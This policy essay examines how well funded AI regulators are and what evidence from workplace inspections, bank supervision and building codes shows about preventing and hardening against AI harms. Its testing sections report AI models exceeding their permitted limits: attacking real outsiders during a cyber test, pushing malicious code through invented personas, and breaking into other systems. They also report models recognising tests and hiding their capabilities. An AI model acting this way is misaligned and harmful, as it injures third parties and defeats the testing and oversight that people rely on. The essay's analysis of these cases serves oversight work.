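Income is not a reliable guide to readiness either. Qiao and colleagues found that the 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall, but that the three poorest countries in the sample were about as well prepared as the eight upper-middle-income ones. Three countries are too few to support a general rule, but the sample does not show readiness rising steadily with wealth.

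Skilled people are harder to find than money. IFP's figure of $350,000 is based on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and IFP thinks senior researchers would need more. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's emergency office, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies it oversees for a small group of experts.

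A government agency's access to an AI model depends on law or the developer's goodwill. According to IFP, the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattack still could not use Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after the company released it to selected organisations. A larger budget would not by itself have given the agency access.

A regulator's computing power depends partly on its budget, but the need for security makes it harder to buy. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a regulator that stores them becomes a target for foreign spies.

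A legislature can grant legal powers at almost no cost, but a regulator needs staff to enforce them. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, notes that Parliament passed laws to protect children in the mills long before it could enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

A state's capacity to tax may still matter for its other work, because replacing old hospital computers or compensating victims could cost far more than funding a regulator.

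### Proposals for a larger American regulator

In mid-2025 the Federation of American Scientists published *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo proposing an enlarged centre called "CAISI+". It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Work had to start immediately for the centre to be fully operational by early 2027. At the end of 2026 the existing centre was still funded at $10 million.

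After the release of Mythos, IFP estimated the cost of two versions of the centre. A limited centre, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. The administration's 2027 request, prepared before Mythos, is $27 million. An equipped centre, at $84 million, could do everything that the government's AI Action Plan asks of it. Its two largest items are $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field.

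The two plans differ most over computing. IFP sets aside 8 per cent of its staff and overhead costs for computing, or about $6 million a year. FAS wants a secure facility, cut off from outside networks, where the government could hold model weights. Earlier research suggested that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for such work, far fewer than developers use for training, so much of the expense would come from protecting the facility against hostile states. Most of the set-up cost is unnecessary if officials can test models adequately on the developers' own systems, but IFP's budget is too small if they need to examine the weights independently.

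OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concentrates on legal powers. Once the centre had enough expertise, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before release. The centre could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If it missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. A centre without the money to finish its tests on time would therefore lose even its power to delay a release. OpenAI also proposes faster hiring at competitive pay, access to classified computers, yearly outside audits of large developers and a federal law that overrides state laws on the same risks.

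These plans would mostly add to what the regulator can do before an incident. Of the three, FAS proposes the most for handling an incident once it starts. Its centre would have an emergency directorate and a direct line to the president, and FAS wants the White House to study whether the centre needs subpoenas for investigating incidents, like those used after plane crashes. IFP's plan would fund help in setting up a network through which banks and utilities could warn each other of AI-enabled attacks. None of the three plans proposes letting the centre itself order a model offline.

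### Capture, politics and cost

A well-funded regulator might still be captured, meaning that it comes to protect the industry it oversees. CAISI's mandate raises this concern because the centre is meant to test the industry's products while also serving as the industry's main contact in government and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Britain's new AI biosecurity lab, which is separate from the institute, will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

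The British institute has recruited several of its leaders from AI developers. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, became its vice-chair in September 2026. A regulator would struggle to test these systems without people who have built them, and such careers do not show that anyone has been lenient with a former employer. The risk of leniency is greater where a company can withdraw its cooperation, because the staff then have a practical reason not to offend it.

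Political direction is a more immediate worry in Washington. The Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of plans to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments, and Congress began asking why in August. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

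Both sides have a point, because emergency powers and testing powers need different safeguards. In an emergency, the regulator must be able to reach someone with the authority to act, which is why FAS wants a direct line. Test results are more believable when no politician can withhold them.

Britain has a milder version of the problem. Jade Leung, vice-chair of the AI Security Institute, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request to meet the institute was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

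The other common objection is that regulation slows innovation. The Trump administration has made this case against state laws, and in December 2025 it set up a task force to challenge them in court. Companies also dislike having to satisfy different rules in each state. The laws now in force probably impose only a modest burden, since CSIS found that the bills that passed largely mirror what developers already do. Compulsory testing could impose a larger one by delaying every release. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that hasty rules could entrench policies that do not work.

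These objections apply unevenly to the two columns. A testing requirement burdens developers every year, whether or not anything goes wrong, while a power to stop a model makes investors nervous but otherwise burdens developers little until someone uses it. The objection that regulation slows innovation is therefore weakest against the emergency powers that most regulators lack. The fear of political abuse is strongest for those same powers, because a government that can take a company's main product offline within hours can also threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

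## Prevention: testing, rules and inspection

Most of an AI regulator's powers apply before an incident, so their value depends largely on how much harm supervision prevents. Disaster statistics are a poor guide to this because a state that wants fewer floods builds the dikes itself, since a river has no owner to inspect, whereas an AI regulator has to work through companies. It sets a standard, inspects a company against it and makes the company fix any faults. Other companies may then fix their own faults because they expect to be inspected next.

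Governments have long supervised factories and banks this way, and economists have measured what happens when inspectors visit and when they stop visiting.

### Random inspections in California

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether inspections prevent injuries. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, so the firms they inspect look more dangerous than the rest. Injury rates also tend to fall after a bad year, even without an inspection. Random selection avoids both problems, and between 1996 and 2006 California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen.

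Inspections reduced the number of injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries, measured by workers' compensation claims, by 26 per cent. The decline lasted at least five years, the longest period in the study. Because costs fell further than injuries, the average injury must have become cheaper:

**cost per injury: (1 − 0.26) ÷ (1 − 0.094) = 0.74 ÷ 0.906 ≈ 0.82**

On these figures, frequency fell by about 9 per cent and average severity by about 18 per cent. The severity figure is a ratio of two estimates, each with its own margin of error, so it is only a rough guide. Average severity may have fallen because the same accidents did less harm, or because inspections prevented the worst accidents and left the minor ones. An inspector who makes a firm put a guard on a saw, for example, prevents amputations but not sprained backs. Either way, costly injuries became rarer. In Tol's flood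 data, by contrast, countries with more tax revenue had fewer deadly floods but more deaths in each.

Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers used insurance claims instead of firms' own injury logs because inspectors often find gaps in the logs and order firms to fill them. Recorded injuries can therefore rise after an inspection even if real ones fall. In the late 1980s, after the federal government fined a few very large manufacturing plants for poor record-keeping, reported injury rates at plants of that size more than doubled. A good AI regulator could look harmful for the same reason if it made companies report incidents they used to keep to themselves.

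The study is almost a randomised trial. The researchers did not know the full list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names, so they built the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms they visited. The Department of Labor therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate, but notes that injuries in the two groups followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

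Inspections did no detectable damage to the firms. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others, and employment and payroll did not fall. The estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a drop of 8 per cent.

The study has two limits as evidence about AI. It did not measure deterrence, so if the uninspected firms also became more careful, the true effect of having an inspectorate is larger than 9 per cent. It also covered 818 small firms, with 34 employees on average and everyday kinds of injuries, so it could not show whether inspection prevents an explosion that kills hundreds.

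### Savings banks that lost their supervisors

Bank failures are closer to the losses that worry AI regulators, because a single one can cost the public hundreds of millions of dollars. In the early 1980s, regional federal offices supervised America's savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans. In September 1983 the office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly for better transport links. Thirty-seven of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned, leaving only two field supervisors for almost 500 institutions. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

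The rules did not change during those years, and neither did supervision in the rest of the country. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, could therefore measure what supervision adds to existing rules. The detailed figures are in a longer working version, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*. By the end of 1985, risky property investments at the unsupervised institutions had risen by about seven percentage points of assets relative to institutions elsewhere. The unsupervised institutions also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster. They reported more capital, but only by using accounting devices, and their core capital fell by about one percentage point of assets.

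The collapse of an oil and property boom centred on Texas is the obvious alternative explanation, but the pattern also appeared when Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, two states with little oil. It did not appear at commercial banks, which had a different supervisor, in the same five states.

Failures became both more frequent and more costly. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk raised the odds of failure by 30 per cent. In the rest of the country, about 26 per cent of institutions failed, which is odds of 0.35 (0.26/0.74). Raising those odds by 30 per cent gives 0.46, a failure rate of about 31 per cent. That is roughly 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion. Failures in the five states were also 30 per cent more costly as a share of assets, even after adjusting for differences between institutions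 and places.

Failures cost more for two reasons. The failed institutions held more bad loans, which buyers refused to take and the insurance fund had to absorb. They also stayed open too long, and a year before closure they were about three times as likely as failed institutions elsewhere to have less capital than required. So a supervisor who limits risk-taking in good times also limits the damage from the failures that happen anyway. However, the evidence on severity is weaker than the evidence on risk-taking, because it compares failures in different regions without a measurement from before the move. The comparison with commercial banks again supports the finding, since their failures were not clearly more expensive in the five states than elsewhere.

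Supervision returned in early 1986, when the other regional offices lent 250 staff for a six-week wave of inspections. The build-up of extra risk stopped when they arrived, even though they knew nothing about the institutions beforehand. Their work led to enforcement actions and more than 500 criminal referrals, but it could not undo the loans that the institutions had already made.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, found a similar result for larger banks. It compared similar banks that received different amounts of supervisory attention because of how they ranked by size in their region. The more closely supervised banks held safer loans and suffered less in downturns, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

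### From a capability test to a delayed release

An AI regulator's inspection starts with a dangerous-capability test. The tester gives the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, that require skills that would matter if it helped a criminal or acted without permission. Testers often ask the developer to switch off its misuse filters so they can see the most the model can do. The result is reassuring if the model fails easy tasks, but if it passes nearly all the tasks, the tester learns only that they were too easy.

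In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic rather than on the test alone.

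Some tests have led directly to repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre, then called CAISI, had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but it had an obvious commercial reason to do so. It is harder to predict what a developer would do if a repair meant months of delay, because neither the American centre nor Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can require a repair, or even a test. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had for the first time released a new model without giving it to the institute.

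After the test, a reviewer examines the developer's safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed examples. Its argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, rests on several claims: models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, the expected harm from known misalignment is low, severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably stop much of what remained. The reviewer looks for the weakest claim and asks how much of the conclusion depends on it.

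METR, not a government, has so far published the most searching reviews of Anthropic's cases. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February 2026 edition, which argued that models automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. METR did not think the report adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed. The review therefore improved the report, which is useful, but a better-argued report does not by itself make a model safer.

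Reviewers also lack an agreed standard. The savings-bank supervisors had a rough guide to which property loans were risky, because until 1980 their agency required more capital against commercial property and construction loans than against ordinary mortgages. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nothing similar exists for the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score on a company's benchmarks may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. She thinks talk of "auditing" safety claims is premature while companies make so few checkable claims.

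A regulator can attach conditions to a release or delay it if the reviewer is not satisfied. The compulsory review in OpenAI's blueprint has a deadline and no veto, so it would give the government little power to do either. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, analysed OpenAI's text provision by provision in June 2026 and concluded that such a review binds developers only in proportion to the agency's capacity. An agency with three teams that each need a month to test a model could handle 36 models a year if developers spaced them evenly. But if five developers finished models in the same month, two models would go out untested, and this may well happen when competition is fiercest.

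Khan suggests that a missed deadline should trigger a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She also questions the need for a new industry of private auditors when there are only about five frontier developers, since government staff could assess them directly and would not depend on them for fees. Anthropic has proposed a stricter plan than OpenAI's, modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

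A veto could reduce severity as well as frequency, because it would be aimed at the models capable of the most damage. In the example of the hundred floods, it would resemble a dike that holds back large floods and lets small ones through. But a national regulator that holds back a dangerous model may gain less than a year before anyone can download a similar one. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

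Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the access of an employee, citing the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has, and it had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news article (Akinai, 2026). In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, is too close socially to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke.

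The savings-bank study supports part of each position. On-site supervisors changed behaviour quickly, but they could demand corrections from a board of directors, and officials above them could remove managers or close the institution. METR's staff can only inspect and publish what they find. That may deter a company that cares about its reputation, but it is much less than a bank supervisor can do.

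### A test that caused an incident

In July 2026, a test by the British institute harmed nobody but came close to doing so. AISI's *Incident Report* says that seven models made a total of 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The testers had switched off the developers' filters and left the models connected to the internet so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, a model went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations.

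| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The behaviour began on 25 July. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, not because of any technical barrier.

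Several causes lay in how the institute ran the test. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the model to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted limits. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. The institute had accepted the risk of an open internet connection when models were weaker and did not reconsider that decision soon enough. It has since tightened its network controls and introduced monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

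Private testing has gone wrong too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests that a partner company had built. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August.

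A regulator that tests dangerous models therefore creates new hazards, even if it lowers the chance that a released model does harm. It also tests under unusual conditions, with the most capable models, the filters off and tasks that reward persistence. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test. These risks are not an argument against testing, since the institute's exercise let it find a kind of deception it had not expected before that configuration was released more widely. But the damage a test can do depends on how well the tester contains it, and a poorly funded regulator is likely to skimp on containment.

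### Models that recognise a test

Safety testing relies on a model behaving in the test as it will in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models which can undermine oversight, for instance by recognising a test and hiding what they can do, are now a major practical challenge for testers. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only 40 per cent of the dangerous ones, and the chance that a model which passes is dangerous rises to about 6 per cent.

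Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. After the July incident, researchers at the British institute replayed the scenario in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced behaviour. In another variation, the model attacked just as often when the researchers told it that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*).

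Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as serious evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That is sensible, because a model that will attack whenever it concludes that the people affected are simulated could wrongly reach that conclusion about real people.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. A factory inspector who orders a guard for a saw can come back and see the guard, but an AI regulator that orders a developer to correct a model's behaviour may be unable to tell whether the developer has corrected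 it or has only taught the model to behave well when it recognises a test.

### Risk inside the company

A test before release comes too late to prevent harm from a model the company is already using privately. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Anthropic's August report also covers an unreleased model, "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic itself reviews such models before its staff use them, so the check is not independent. Under OpenAI's blueprint, certified outsiders would periodically assess powerful models in internal use, but neither the methods nor the certified assessors exist yet.

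METR's reviews are the best outside evidence on these internal risks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause one, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

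The review was fairly light. It relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact it, though it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. METR had far more access when it reviewed a different section, on the risks of models automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again found that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

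If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, Anthropic's safety record up to July is due to the limited capability of its models. Limited capability reduces both the chance of a catastrophe and the damage one could do, but this protection weakens with each more capable model, even if the company and its reviewers work as carefully as before. A regulator that judged its success by the absence of catastrophes would not notice the change. To find out whether prevention is working, it would have to ask the developer for evidence that the safeguards would hold against a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

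## Hardening: making the same incident do less damage

A regulator that cannot be sure a model's safeguards will hold can still ask what the model could damage if they failed. Hardening those targets helps regardless of what caused the hazard. A hospital with up-to-date software is safer from both a criminal using a downloaded model and an AI agent acting outside its permitted limits. The best measurements of how much hardening helps come from building codes, because they change how houses are built without affecting the storms.

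### Roofs in Florida

Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in 1992 and damaged about 100,000 more. Florida responded with a strict statewide building code, enacted in 2001, which required new homes to have stronger roof-to-wall connections, thicker roof decking and, in some areas, impact-resistant windows. *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) used ten years of insurance records to estimate that the code reduced windstorm losses by up to 72 per cent.

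*Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*, from The Journalist's Resource, describes the design of an earlier version of the study. The records covered about one Florida home in eight and contained 593,663 claims worth more than $8 billion. The researchers added the wind speed and duration of 18 tropical cyclones to separate the effect of the code from that of storm strength.

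In *Building for disaster* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2021), the same researchers explain that homes built to the code suffered 53 per cent less damage and were also less likely to make a claim. If the 53 per cent refers to homes that did make a claim, the figures imply how much rarer claims became:

**chance of a claim: (1 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.53) = 0.28 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 0.60**

Claims were therefore about 40 per cent rarer, and the average claim was about half the size. For a homeowner, those are the probability of harm and its severity. For the state, both are part of the severity of the hurricane:

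**damage from one hurricane = homes in its path × share of homes damaged × average damage per damaged home**

The code lowers the last two factors but doesn't change how often hurricanes arrive. The same will be true of a cyberattack that reaches a thousand hospitals. Each hospital that keeps the attacker out makes the incident smaller, though its staff would call that prevention.

A study of Hurricane Irma in 2017 found a smaller effect. David Wolf and Kenji Takeuchi located damaged roofs by looking for blue tarpaulins in drone and satellite images, then compared homes built just before and just after the code took effect. According to Kobe University's *Image analysis of blue-tarped rooftops underscores the effectiveness of stronger building codes* (2026), the newer homes were 22 per cent less likely to suffer wind damage, and damage was 27 per cent less severe when it occurred.

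The severity figure appears to be a mistake in the university's summary. In *Are Building Codes an Effective Adaptation to Wind Risk?*, Wolf and Takeuchi report a 27 per cent fall in damaged roof area across 47,224 homes in one county, including the more than nine in ten that had no damage. In the raw averages for that county, 10.8 per cent of the older homes had damage against 4.7 per cent of the newer ones, but the area per damaged home was nearly the same, at roughly 19 and 18 square metres. The code therefore seems to have worked in Irma mainly by preventing roof damage altogether.

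The total effect is also much lower than 72 per cent. Age may explain part of the gap, since the insurance study compared homes from different decades, and newer roofs are stronger whatever the rules. Simmons and colleagues calculated that the code saved $6 for every extra $1 of building cost. If losses fell by only 27 per cent, the saving would be a little over $2 by the same calculation, so the code would still be worth having.

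### Wildfires in California

California's wildfire codes allow a cleaner comparison. After a firestorm in Oakland killed 25 people in 1991, the state began to require fire-resistant roofs in hazardous areas. In 2008 it extended the rules to walls, vents, windows and decks. (To earn the top rating, a roofing material must resist a burning brand a foot square for 90 minutes in a high wind.)

*Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2021) studies 55,408 houses exposed to 112 wildfires in five western states. The fires destroyed 39 per cent of the houses. The paper compares houses of different ages on the same street in the same fire, so the houses in each comparison faced almost identical flames. A house built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a reduction of 40 per cent.

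Houses built after the rules changed were more likely to survive. Their age alone cannot explain this, because houses of the same age in places without a code showed no clear improvement. Those places had programmes that gave homeowners information and incentives to protect their houses voluntarily, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that compulsory standards improve survival more than voluntary programmes do. The code also protected neighbouring houses, because fire spreads from building to building. A house less than ten metres from one that met the code was 2.5 percentage points less likely to burn.

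How much a building code reduces damage depends on the state's capacity to enforce it. *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2017) notes that the reduction in risk depends on both what the code requires and how seriously local governments apply it. The International Code Council's *Building Codes* cites a federal estimate that poor enforcement in Miami-Dade County accounted for a quarter of the $16 billion in insured losses from Hurricane Andrew. The council writes model codes, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

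Building codes also work slowly. WLRN (2023) reported that about 69 per cent of the properties in the area reached by Hurricane Ian's winds in 2022 dated from before 2000. Suppose the code cuts losses by 72 per cent in the newer homes and does nothing for the rest. If all the homes are equally valuable and exposed, total losses fall by only 22 per cent (0.31 × 0.72), two decades after the state acted. Refitting old houses would reduce losses sooner, but Baylis and Boomhower find that a full refit is worth its cost only where the fire hazard is extreme.

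### The levee effect

Protection can make a failure more damaging. When a levee keeps a river out, people build behind it, so the rare flood that comes over the top can destroy more.

Suppose a flood destroys all 1,000 homes in a town once every 10 years on average, and a levee cuts that to once every 100 years. If the town stays the same size, expected losses fall from 100 homes a year to 10. If the levee leads the town to grow to 15,000 homes, expected losses rise to 150 a year, and a single flood destroys 15 times as many homes. The levee reduces expected losses only if the town grows less than tenfold, and any growth increases the number of homes a single flood can destroy.

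Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, argues that federal efforts to make hazardous areas safer substantially increased the potential for catastrophic losses. He calls this the safe development paradox and argues that it helps explain the damage from Katrina.

A government can counter the effect by controlling what people build in high-risk areas. Ostriker and Russo (2022), in *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets*, studied Florida rules that discouraged construction in these areas and led builders to raise more of the new houses above flood level. Using a model of where people choose to live, they estimate that the rules reduced expected flood damage by 60 per cent, with a quarter of the reduction coming from relocation.

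An AI regulator could cause a levee effect of its own. If its approval convinces hospitals and power companies that AI agents are safe, they may let the agents control more equipment, and a rare failure would then affect more of it. This is conjecture, since nobody has measured it. If it is right, a regulator that makes incidents rarer should also monitor how much depends on the systems it approves.

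### From houses to software

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set out the framework for this approach in AI policy. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. The term comes from climate policy, which distinguishes adaptation (preparing for a warmer climate) from mitigation (cutting emissions).

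Bernardi and colleagues divide harm from AI into three steps. Someone uses an AI system dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm has a wider impact. Society can intervene before each step, through avoidance, defence and remedy respectively. For a terrorist attack on a power grid, avoidance could mean making attackers easier to catch, defence could mean fixing flaws in the grid's software, and remedy could mean backup power for hospitals. Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and do not estimate how well any of them works.

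The main measures that people propose for AI affect different terms of the loss formula:

| Measure | Effect on losses | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Patching software | Fewer machines are open to a given attack | Software makers, then every user |
| Replacing weak cryptography | Less data and fewer systems are open to an attacker who can break the old methods | Standards agencies, then every operator |
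| Screening DNA orders | Attackers find it harder to obtain a dangerous pathogen | Companies that make DNA to order |
| Backup power and spare systems | A successful attack does less harm | Hospitals and utilities |

Unlike the other measures, screening DNA orders reduces only the chance of an attack. A supplier can refuse to make part of a dangerous virus, but that refusal doesn't help people once a virus is spreading. Vaccines and hospital capacity reduce the severity of biological incidents.

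The idea has gained support since 2024. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience one of the four pillars of their research agenda, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Their priorities include faster patching and worldwide screening of DNA orders. They also report that new models have abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. This helps defenders only if they can fix the flaws as fast as the models find them.

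### Project Glasswing

Bernardi and colleagues recommended that companies release frontier models in stages to give society time to adapt. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. These defenders had a head start of about two months before Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

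Anthropic supplied the model and chose who could use it, and the participating organisations did the repairs. Government did little to limit the exposure, and even the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure had no access to the model in the first weeks. A small water company outside the programme could benefit only if a participant happened to fix software the company used and the company then installed the fix.

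OpenAI made a similar choice in September. It said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability and that it would initially limit the most powerful of those capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). These decisions probably reduced the number of systems attackers could reach, but they depended on each company's willingness to hold back a product while preparing to sell shares.

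### Weak cryptography

Public capacity mattered more in cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) provided early evidence that AI could find weaknesses in cryptography. It described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. No production system was using HAWK, so the discovery exposed nobody, and hardening takes the least effort at that stage, before anyone depends on the system.

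On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

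Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. These methods rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the government's guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The two AI developers moved up their own migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027.

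The companies limited the exposure by finding the weaknesses and choosing to report them, which the government's AI testing centre had no power to make them do. But advice to move to something safer helps only if something safer exists. NIST, which houses the testing centre, had already published post-quantum standards because of the threat from quantum computers. It then needed that capacity for a different hazard, which fits Besley and Persson's argument that states must invest before they know what they will need.

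The government also needed people who could judge whether the companies were right. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains why this can be difficult. Anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers the keys. A subtler improvement may need a formal proof, and experts must then check that the proof is about the right statement. When the methods are secret, only experts whom the companies or the government trust can check it.

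The disclosure does not show that the damage will be smaller. The NSA can urge private organisations to migrate, but the wildfire evidence suggests that many will be slow unless a rule requires it. If the weaknesses affect encryption, an attacker could still read encrypted messages copied before the sender migrated.

### Attackers choose their targets

Partial hardening protects less against an attacker than against a random fault, because an attacker can look for unprotected targets. Suppose 80 of 100 hospitals have patched a flaw. A fault that strikes ten hospitals at random will harm two on average, instead of ten before the patch. An attacker who can hit ten hospitals can still harm ten by finding them among the 20 that are unpatched. Patching reduces the number this attacker can harm only when fewer than ten hospitals remain unpatched, so with 95 patched, the attacker can harm five.

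Partial hardening helps because real attackers have to spend time and money searching for openings. But AI reduces both, and an AI agent pursuing a goal can search just as a criminal does. A patch can even help attackers at first, because they can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. In the wildfire study, every safer house benefited both its owner and the neighbours. Against an attacker, much of the benefit may come from protecting the last few targets, which are often the organisations with the least money and the oldest computers. A capable state could make a large difference by paying to protect them.

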